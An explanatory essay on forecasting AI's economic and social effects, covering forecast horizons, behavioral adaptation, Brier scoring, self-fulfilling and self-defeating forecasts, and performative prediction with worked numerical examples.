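# Time Horizons and Behavioral Adaptation in Forecasts of AI's Effects

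## Why do dates and reactions matter to a forecast of AI's effects?

Forecasts of AI's effects are predictions of how artificial intelligence will change jobs, wages, learning, security, prices and other parts of social life. Economists, AI companies, governments and professional forecasters make them, and other people use them to make decisions, such as which courses a state should fund or which degree a student should start. Such forecasts are hard to make because AI changes quickly and because people change what they do once a system is in use. Users learn when to rely on it, employers rearrange jobs around it, and criminals look for ways to exploit it or get past it. Such a change is a *behavioral adaptation*, whether people are responding to an AI system or only to a forecast about one. Because of these adaptations, a forecast can be right at six months and wrong at five years, even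 if the forecaster understood the technology well.

Consider an invented claim about coding assistants, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software on request: "AI coding assistants will cut the need for programmers by 30 percent." The claim is too incomplete to be true or false. It has no date, and a 30 percent cut might not happen by next summer but still happen by 2040. It also has no baseline. Suppose that without AI the number of programming jobs would have grown by 40 percent over ten years. A 30 percent cut from that level would leave 98 jobs for every 100 today, a drop hardly anyone would notice, while a 30 percent cut from today's number would leave 70. Finally, the claim doesn't specify whether employers, customers and programmers react. Firms might order more software once it costs less, or programmers might move into work that the assistants do badly.

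Even the word "need" in the programmer claim could mean jobs, hours, vacancies or pay. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, asks authors to apply a clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the thing happened. A clairvoyant who heard the programmer claim would have to ask what the speaker meant. For forecasts about work, Lee (2026), in *Position*, asks for a stated outcome, level of aggregation and horizon. The level matters because a team may finish a project in 30 percent fewer hours while the country employs more programmers.

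### Capability, adoption and effect

A *capability claim* is about what a system can do, an *adoption claim* is about how much people use it, and an *effect claim* is about what changes as a result. The programmer claim is an effect claim, though people who make such claims often argue for them by citing what a system can do.

All three kinds of evidence exist for computing jobs. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, combined older ratings of which tasks language models could speed up with records of what people used Claude for. According to the ratings, a language model, alone or with extra software, could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Actual use of Claude covered 33 percent of them. Unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations had not risen measurably since late 2022 relative to workers with no exposure,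 although there were tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. The usage records come from one company's products, so they miss work that people do with other models, and the unemployment comparison could detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more. Even with these limits, the findings show that the 94 percent figure alone would have been a poor basis for predicting actual use or effects on employment.

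Journalists and policymakers regularly guess AI's effects from its capabilities. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) matched the skills of 151 million American workers against more than 13,000 AI tools and estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7 percent of wages. The paper presents this as a measure of capability that "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects", and compares the index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the ground is exposed but not when an earthquake will happen. Smith (2025) covered the work for Fortune in *MIT report*, under a headline saying that AI "can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The headline changed a share of wage value into a share of workers, and "can perform" into "can replace". Smith included the caveat further down the article, where fewer people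 read.

The ratings behind Anthropic's 94 percent come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs*, which counted a task as exposed if a language model tool could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. By that measure, 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. *AI Exposure Scores*, by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), traced how later studies and policy analyses came to treat these scores as answers to questions about who will need help and when. The scores rate one generation of models, from early 2023, against an American list of tasks, and Lund and colleagues call them "signals, not forecasts". Updating them does not obviously help. When another team applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

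AI's capabilities run far ahead of its effects because several stages separate the two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists them: developers find a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and then people and institutions adapt. In his coding example, the method is a language model, the product is an AI code editor, the early users are individuals who build simple apps with it, and a possible later adaptation is highly personalized software. Not every capability becomes a tool, and not every tool finds users. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) finds, from agent configurations on the code-sharing site GitHub, that the occupations best placed to automate their own work are not the ones doing it. If that holds more widely, ranking occupations by capability may not predict even the order in which they adopt AI, let alone how much they adopt it.

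AI can affect jobs without being adopted, because employers act on what they expect it to do. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. It would be a mistake to infer from the anticipatory cuts that AI was doing the work.

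### The forecast horizon

The *forecast horizon* is the time between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in May 2025 about May 2030 has a horizon of five years.

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Both men may turn out to be right, because they were talking about different dates. Amodei was wrong at the one-year end of his range, but nobody can judge the five-year end before May 2030. Even then, he will be hard to hold to the forecast, because he said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability.

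The word "horizon" has another use in discussions of AI, and it is easy to confuse the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, the 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. GPT-5, for instance, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The number is a measure of difficulty. It is not a date, and it is not how long the model can work unattended, a misreading that one of the measure's creators corrects in a note from METR (2026). Nor does a time horizon of eight hours mean that AI can do every eight-hour working day, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs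 and need less background knowledge. In the terms used above, METR's time horizon is evidence for a capability claim. One can of course forecast it: "the best model will have a time horizon of 100 hours in two years" has a forecast horizon of two years. (METR would need new tasks to check it. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.)

### Fixed and adapted behavior

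A *fixed-behavior forecast* assumes that everyone goes on acting as they did before the AI system arrived. An *adapted-behavior forecast* includes the reactions that the forecaster expects by a stated date. Suppose an AI assistant saves programmers 30 percent of their hours. In a fixed-behavior forecast, a firm with the same orders needs 30 percent fewer programmer hours. An adapted-behavior forecast also accounts for what the firm does with the savings, whether customers order more at a lower price, and what the programmers do next. These reactions could make the drop in hours smaller, cancel it, or turn it into an increase.

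Economists draw a related distinction. A *partial-equilibrium* estimate of one effect holds prices and other people's choices fixed. A *general-equilibrium* estimate lets them adjust until wages, prices, orders and employment settle together. An adapted-behavior forecast is similar to a general-equilibrium estimate, but it may also have to include changes outside markets, such as in a student's study habits or a burglar's methods. Experiments that give an AI tool to some workers and not others produce partial-equilibrium estimates by design. Their results are credible for the workplace studied but, as Lee notes, offer little guidance on how far the tool will spread or where the wider labor market will settle.

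*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the economy, and its forecast includes both dates and at least one of the main reactions. In its model, AI automates a growing share of mental work between 2026 and 2030, and the people it displaces have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment.

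Over a few weeks, a forecast that assumes fixed behavior may be better than one that includes people's reactions, because most people do go on as before and every reaction a forecaster adds is another assumption that can fail. Lee makes this complaint about economists' models of whole labor markets, whose numerical predictions can change greatly with small changes in the assumptions. The problem arises when a forecaster applies a fixed-behavior estimate from the first months to a distant date.

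Lee argues, plausibly, that long forecasts are useful even if markets will adjust whatever anyone predicts, because adjustment consists of people acting on expectations. Firms decide whether to invest, workers whether to retrain, and investors what a company is worth, and each of these decisions requires some forecast.

### Who adapts, and how fast

Three groups do most of the adapting. *Users* change how they work, study and check a system's output. *Markets*, meaning employers, workers, customers and investors, change what they buy, sell, build and pay. *Attackers and defenders* respond to each other. For example, fraudsters find a message that gets past a filter, and the developers retrain the filter. Lawmakers react to all three groups, usually late.

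Reactions to AI differ greatly in speed. As a rough guide, habits shift within weeks or months. A posted price can change overnight, but wages often stay fixed until the next contract or annual review. Learning a new tool takes months, and learning a new occupation takes years. Organizations also need years to redraw jobs, teams and lines of responsibility, and law tends to change even more slowly. Even a small official change can take time. New York became the first American state to ask about AI on its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Lee puts the effects on work in a similar order, with time saved on single tasks coming early, and reorganization, retraining and economy-wide adjustment coming later.

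An effect of AI can grow, fade or reverse after its first month. A clinic that buys software to draft its letters saves a few minutes per patient at first, and much more once it has rebuilt its appointments around the software. A filter for AI-written scam mail catches most of it in the first month but less each month after, as the senders test their messages against it. A firm that stops hiring junior programmers saves their salaries right away, but some years later it may spend more than those savings to hire experienced ones, because it and its competitors trained too few. A forecaster who measured only the first month would underestimate the clinic's savings and overestimate the filter's benefit, and could mistake the firm's eventual loss for a gain.

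*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that some effects went unpredicted because they arise from people and technology together, which makes them hard to work out from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialized.

### How forecasts are scored

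Judging a forecast requires determining whether the predicted event happened. *Resolution criteria* specify what counts as the event, the date by which it must happen, and the source used to check. The question "Will the US decline as a world power?" has no such criteria. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, including whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

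Most serious forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome seldom refutes a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because such events should fail three times in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 70 percent events happen about 70 percent of the time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The forecasters were overconfident: when they gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time.

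Calibration alone is not enough, though. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can give 30 percent every morning and be perfectly calibrated, while telling nobody which days to carry an umbrella. Brier's score takes account of both things. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that unemployment will pass some threshold by a stated date. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Always answering 50 percent earns 0.25 on every question, so an average above that is worse than a shrug.

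The score squares the error to reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who reports f should expect a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. With a true chance of 70 percent, a forecaster who reports 70 percent expects 0.21, while one who rounds up to certainty expects 0.30. Brier's ten sample forecasts averaged about 0.095 on this scale, compared with 0.21 for forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every day. (His original formula counted rain and no rain separately, so his published figures are twice as large.) More recently, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.086 for people with outstanding forecasting records and 0.103 for the best AI systems then on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability.

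A good average score can hide a poor long-range record if most of the questions closed within months. Lee therefore recommends scoring forecasts repeatedly and at different horizons. This takes a long time for forecasts of AI's effects on work, because a five-year forecast has no final score for five years, and statistical agencies may keep revising the employment figures after that.

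## Can a public forecast come true if people act on it?

A forecast about people can change the outcome because people may act on it, whereas Brier's forecasters at the Weather Bureau could not change the weather by forecasting rain. A *reflexive forecast* is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. It is *self-fulfilling* if publication raises that chance and *self-defeating* if publication lowers it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers take it and the road fills up.

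The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, thought that reactions like these made economic forecasting impossible. In a 1928 book, he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). If the forecaster allows for the reaction and publishes a corrected figure, people react to that figure too, so it also needs correcting, and so on without end. Morgenstern compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do. He thought the problem was worse in an economy because it has more than two players.

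Reactions to a forecast can also help make it come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot pay them all at once, and it fails within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He mentions the opposite case, which he calls the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

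Merton saw that a self-fulfilling forecast undermines the evidence needed to judge it. Someone who starts a rumor that a bank will fail can point to its closure as proof of having been right. Brier's score has the same weakness. Someone who gave the bank a 95 percent chance of failing, and so started a run on it, would get an excellent score of 0.0025, while someone whose warning prevented a disaster would score terribly. To find out whether a belief caused the facts that seem to support it, one has to see what happens when people stop acting on it. Merton's example was the belief among white trade unionists that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature. The unions excluded Black workers, which left many of them little choice but to take jobs at firms whose staff were on strike. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, the strikebreaking almost disappeared.

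### The fixed-point argument

Two papers published in 1954 proposed a solution to Morgenstern's paradox. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, which can fall if farmers believe a forecast of high prices and plant more. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a published forecast may draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three asked whether a forecast could equal the outcome it causes.

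Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a *private prediction*, which nobody else hears and which therefore changes nothing, from a *public prediction*. Take an invented case. A labor agency knows that if it keeps quiet, 60 percent of a region's clerks will be out of work in five years. If it publishes a forecast, some clerks will retrain, and the higher the forecast, the more of them will do so. Let p be the share that the agency publishes and y the share who end up out of work, and suppose that

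y = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the agency publishes its private prediction of 0.6, the outcome is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the forecast is twice the outcome. If it publishes 0.4, the outcome is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the forecast is right. A forecast that still matches the outcome after people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. Setting the outcome y equal to the forecast p in y = 0.6 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4.

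In this example, an agency that kept correcting its forecast would also converge on the correct one. Publishing 0.3 would yield 0.45, publishing 0.45 would yield 0.375, and each miss would be half the size of the one before. But the 1954 argument does not depend on such a sequence. When the philosopher Roger Buck read it that way, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem. If the reaction were stronger, with y = 1 − p, publishing 0.7 would yield 0.3, publishing 0.3 would yield 0.7, and the corrections would alternate forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

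Simon's proof that a fixed point exists can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A second line, running from the left edge to the right edge, shows the outcome once people react to each forecast. It must start on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and end on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any forecast where it does comes true. For several linked forecasts, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

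So Morgenstern was wrong to think that people's reactions alone make a forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani went further and concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events was making a correct private prediction. Their conclusion was too optimistic for several reasons.

### Objections to the 1954 result

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the reaction jump. Suppose the region's government pays for retraining only if the published forecast is at least 50 percent. With retraining, 20 percent of the clerks end up out of work, and without it, 80 percent do. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, because those below 50 percent are too low and the rest are too high.

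Such thresholds are common in practice. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors, who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student near the cutoff gets help, and so make a large difference to the result.

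Some of Simon's critics thought that even small jumps in people's reactions invalidated his proof. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert, debating Simon in 1982, objected to the proof's use of continuous quantities. He also thought the proof redundant, since published election forecasts had already come true. Barrow, a cosmologist, argued similarly in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. Strictly speaking this is correct, but it matters little if the jumps are small. In an electorate of 1,000, the vote share moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. If the reaction never jumps by more than one such step, some forecast will be right to within a tenth of a point, and nobody expects a poll to be more accurate than that. Large jumps are a more serious problem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a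 1995 argument by Henshel that smooth reactions are so unlike real social life that the 1954 theorem rarely applies.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, even when a fixed point exists, finding it requires knowing the entire reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the clerks believe the labor agency, the outcome is y = 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 0.48. An agency that expected everyone to believe it and published 0.4 would see 50 percent of clerks out of work. That miss might lead even fewer clerks to believe the next forecast, which would change the correct figure again.

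Making a correct public forecast is no easier when only one person's reaction matters. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecaster who is unsure how a decision maker will respond, where the decision maker follows a rule like those economists use to describe how central banks set interest rates. Even if the decision maker takes the forecast at face value, the forecaster does best by reporting something other than what would happen if the decision maker did nothing. For whole economies, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. These results support the complaint in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another reply to Simon from 1982, that what he needed to prove was not really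 mathematical. A theorem can show only what follows from an assumed reaction, so we need evidence about people to know how they actually react.

A forecaster can also have several forecasts to choose from, each of which would come true if published. Suppose a famous analyst forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If the forecast is 30 percent or lower, 10 percent withdraw. If it is 70 percent or higher, 90 percent do, and in between the share rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent. Forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 percent would all come true. The bank would survive 10 percent of depositors withdrawing but not 90 percent, so by choosing between two equally accurate forecasts, the analyst in effect decides whether the bank fails.

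Several fixed points are possible here because depositors copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road, "hermits". When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster did not know enough to make a correct private one.

An accurate forecast may also help people less than an inaccurate one. If the labor agency forecasts 0.4, it is accurate and 40 percent of clerks end up out of work, whereas an inaccurate forecast of 0.6 lowers that to 30 percent. An agency that cared more about the clerks than about its record would exaggerate, at least until people noticed and stopped believing it.

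### Calibrated by coin flip

Perdomo proved that, despite the jumps, a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts, however people react, by randomizing and trying many times.

To see how randomizing helps, suppose that the labor agency makes forecasts for many similar regions, and that each government pays for retraining only if the forecast for its region is at least 50 percent. The agency flips a coin for each region and publishes either 0.49 or 0.50. In regions that hear 0.49, 80 percent of clerks end up out of work, and in regions that hear 0.50, 20 percent do. On average 50 percent are out of work, and the average forecast is 49.5 percent. Anyone who counts both forecasts as "about 50 percent" will find the agency well calibrated. (Someone who looked at the two groups separately would find both forecasts badly wrong. In the cases that Perdomo works out, the guarantee covers only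 checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.)

The forecaster does not need to know in advance how people will react. Perdomo's procedure publishes a forecast, records the outcome, chooses the next forecast to offset the errors so far, and repeats. At the end, it keeps all the forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires about a hundred times as many trials.

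Forecasts of this kind can be calibrated but uninformative. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated almost perfectly, but the event happens about half the time and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their Brier score is 0.25, the same as for always forecasting 50 percent. If the forecaster had said 0 percent instead, the event would have happened 1 percent of the time, for a much better score of 0.01. The forecaster could not learn this from past records, because all the recorded outcomes followed forecasts near 50 percent, and no other forecast would score better on those outcomes (a condition known as performative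 stability).

Perdomo's proof largely refutes the claim that reactions make accurate public forecasts impossible in principle. His method suits predictions about large numbers of patients or students, but it is little help with a forecast such as Amodei's about American unemployment, because there is only one American economy and it will reach 2030 only once. Running 100 five-year trials in a row would take 500 years, and people would have to keep reacting in the same way throughout. Anyone who makes a single forecast about a whole country still has to know how people will react to it.

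### Do people act on forecasts about AI?

College enrollment seems a natural place to look for such reactions, because choosing a degree is a bet on the job market several years ahead. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reports that U.S. computer science enrollment fell in fall 2025, with declines ranging from 3.6 percent among undergraduates at colleges that grant mainly two-year degrees to 14.0 percent among graduate students. Total college enrollment grew by 1.0 percent over the same year. Computer science enrollment kept falling in spring 2026, while overall undergraduate enrollment grew.

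The Clearinghouse data do not give students' reasons, so they do not show whether AI caused the decline. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall*, which puts the fall 2025 drop among four-year undergraduates at 7.7 percent, notes this and mentions both layoffs at technology companies and fears about AI, in a discipline that has always had ups and downs. A student put off by layoffs is reacting to the current job market, and one who tries a coding assistant and decides to study something else is reacting to an AI system. Neither has necessarily heard or believed a forecast.

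Part of the decline may have little to do with jobs. Some students have probably switched to neighboring subjects. The Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* reports that data science and data analytics programs had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025 and were growing at both undergraduate and graduate level. Graduate computing programs also rely heavily on international students. Total international graduate enrollment fell by 5.9 percent in fall 2025, according to the Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026), and its *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* reports a further 4.3 percent decline that spring. Forecasts about AI may well explain some of the remaining decline. Measuring how much would require comparing students who had heard such forecasts with similar students who had not.

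For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed a representative sample of adults in Germany online. They told a randomly chosen group how far machines could replace people in their occupation, and gave the others no such information. People tended to underestimate the risk to their occupation, especially if the risk was high. Those who received the information worried more about their professional future and expected more change at work. They were also more willing to take further training, by five percentage points among people in highly automatable occupations.

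Without information on how automatable occupations are, people in the most automatable ones were less willing to train than people in safer ones. *Informationsbereitstellung zur Automatisierbarkeit von Berufen erhöht Weiterbildungsbereitschaft* (Freundl, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2024) reports that providing this information closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and all of the corresponding gap in willingness to retrain for a different occupation.

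The researchers chose at random who got the information, so the experiment is good evidence that such information changes people's plans, but weaker evidence about what they go on to do. People can say yes to training in a survey without having to do it. *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers’ labor-market expectations* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2022), the registered plan for the experiment, may be addressing this problem when it includes a question on how much pay people would give up while they trained. The respondents also received a claim about what technology could do in their occupation, with no date by which anyone would lose a job. The survey informed a small number of people while the labor market around them stayed the same. If every clerk in Germany tried to retrain at once, there might not be enough places on the courses, or enough jobs afterwards.

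The five percentage points give a rough idea of how much such a reaction could matter. In the earlier example, 60 percent of a region's clerks will lose their jobs if nobody hears a forecast. If publishing this figure leads an extra 5 clerks in every 100 to train, and training saves all of them from unemployment, then 55 percent will lose their jobs and the forecast will still be fairly good. The reaction would have to be six times as strong to bring the figure down to 30 percent, as in that example. Years of news coverage might have a stronger effect than one screen of a survey, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them.

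Employers may react more strongly than workers, and in the opposite direction. Some executives in the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite had already cut staff because of what they expected AI to do. Employers who cut jobs early because they believe a forecast of mass unemployment make it more likely to come true, even as workers who retrain make it less likely. Without measuring both reactions, a forecaster cannot tell whether publishing the forecast will make it too high or too low.

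### Why a longer horizon leaves more room for reaction

People's reactions to a forecast can change whether it comes true only if they take effect before the forecast's date. If someone predicts in September how many computer science degrees American colleges will award the following June, publishing the prediction will hardly change the number, because the students who will earn those degrees are already in their final year. A five-year prediction can reach people who have not yet chosen a subject. Training for some professions takes even longer. If medical schools had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, most of the effect on hospitals would have come in the 2020s.

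The labor agency's equation can show how this affects a forecast. We can replace the 0.5 with a number s for the strength of the reaction, so that y = 0.6 − sp, and let s grow with the time people have to retrain. The values of s below are invented, and the starting figure stays at 0.6 for every date so that only the reaction changes.

| Horizon | Strength of reaction (s) | Outcome if the agency publishes 0.60 | Forecast that would come true |
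|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

For a one-month forecast, the agency can publish its private prediction and be right. If it does the same for a one-year forecast, it will be off by 6 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed among errors from other causes. For a five-year forecast, it will be off by 30 points.

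Some reactions are much faster than retraining. Depositors can empty a bank in days, and investors can act today on a prediction about next winter. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Ludwig von Mises imagined a forecast made in May that a boom would continue for several months, with no crash before December. People who believed it would try to sell before December, and their selling would end the boom early. The horizon still matters here, because the months before December give investors time to sell.

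A longer horizon also leaves time for reactions to the first reaction. If a forecast frightens students away from computer science, employers may run short of graduates some years later and raise pay. Higher pay would attract a larger group of students, who might then graduate into a crowded market. Economists call this pattern a cobweb and know it from farming, where growers decide how much to plant long before they know the price. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's argument to such a market in 1964. The swings in price died away if the public forecast was perfect and the market was stable to begin with, but the price never settled if the forecast was less than perfect.

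## What happens to a predictive model when people respond to it?

A labor agency that publishes a five-year forecast gets one result to learn from. A bank's credit model makes thousands of predictions a month, and the bank can retrain it as the results come in. But the predictions affect those results. If the model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank next retrains the model, some of the data will include defaults that the old model helped cause.

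*Performative prediction* is the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field with a 2020 paper of that name, in which they asked whether repeatedly retraining such a model eventually produces one that needs no further change.

As with public forecasts, people's responses to a model's prediction can make it fail or come true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, and the prediction fails. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can itself cause the death.

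### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer chooses. Let θ stand for a model's settings and z for a single case, such as a loan applicant's details and whether the applicant repaid. The *loss*, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on that case. Training a model means finding the θ with the lowest average loss over past cases.

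Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed data with a *distribution map*, the rule that says what data will appear once a developer deploys a given model. They write D(θ) for the data that follow from deploying θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that appear after its own deployment. With E for "average", it is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. There are therefore two senses in which a model can be the best one. A *performatively stable* model, θₛ, is the best model for the data that it brings about:

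θₛ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point, like the self-consistent forecasts of 1954. A *performatively optimal* model, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all:

θₒ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a stable model is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. To test for stability, a developer compares models using only the data that the current model produced. To test for optimality, the developer would have to judge each model on the data that it would itself produce.

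### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a label x, which is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θx. The actual chance is

½ + μx + εθx

Here μ measures how informative the label is about the coin, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the coin's odds toward the predicted odds. The loss is the squared error, as in the Brier score.

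Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and take only the tosses labeled +1. Before anyone deploys a model, these tosses come up heads 70 percent of the time. A model trained on them has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70 percent. Deploying it raises the actual chance to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74 percent, so the prediction is now too low. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which raises the chance to 74.8 percent, and retraining again gives θ = 0.248. Each new θ is μ plus ε times the old one, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that limit, the model correctly predicts a 75 percent chance of heads.

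The stable model is calibrated, but it is not the one with the lowest risk. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original tosses | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated by almost seven percentage points, but it still gets the best score because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the developer retrained the model, θ would fall to 0.27 in the next round and then drift back to 0.25.

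A lender could improve its model's score by making applicants more predictable in a way that harms them, such as charging doubtful applicants so much that they reliably default. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) acknowledge that minimizing performative risk means inducing people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify, which may not be good for them.

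### When does retraining settle?

In the coin example, retraining settled quickly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three letters stand for properties of the reaction and of the loss.

- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the settings change by some small amount, the data shift by at most ε times that amount.
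- *Strong convexity* (γ) measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with one clearly best model at the bottom.
- *Smoothness* (β) limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes a little.

When the data shift, the best model moves by at most β/γ times the size of the shift. People react to a change in the model, and their reactions change the next model by at most εβ/γ times as much. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes get smaller every round. For the coin, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the distance to the stable point falls by four fifths each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

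Retraining can continue forever without reaching a stable model if any of the conditions fails. Suppose the loss is linear rather than bowl-shaped and equals yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is a small fraction of the θ the developer last deployed. If the developer deploys a positive θ, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. The model keeps switching between these two values, however weakly people react. Perdomo and colleagues constructed other examples of failure for losses that are not smooth and for reactions at or above the threshold. If the reaction jumps at a cutoff, as when a government pays for worker retraining only above a certain forecast, there may be no stable model.

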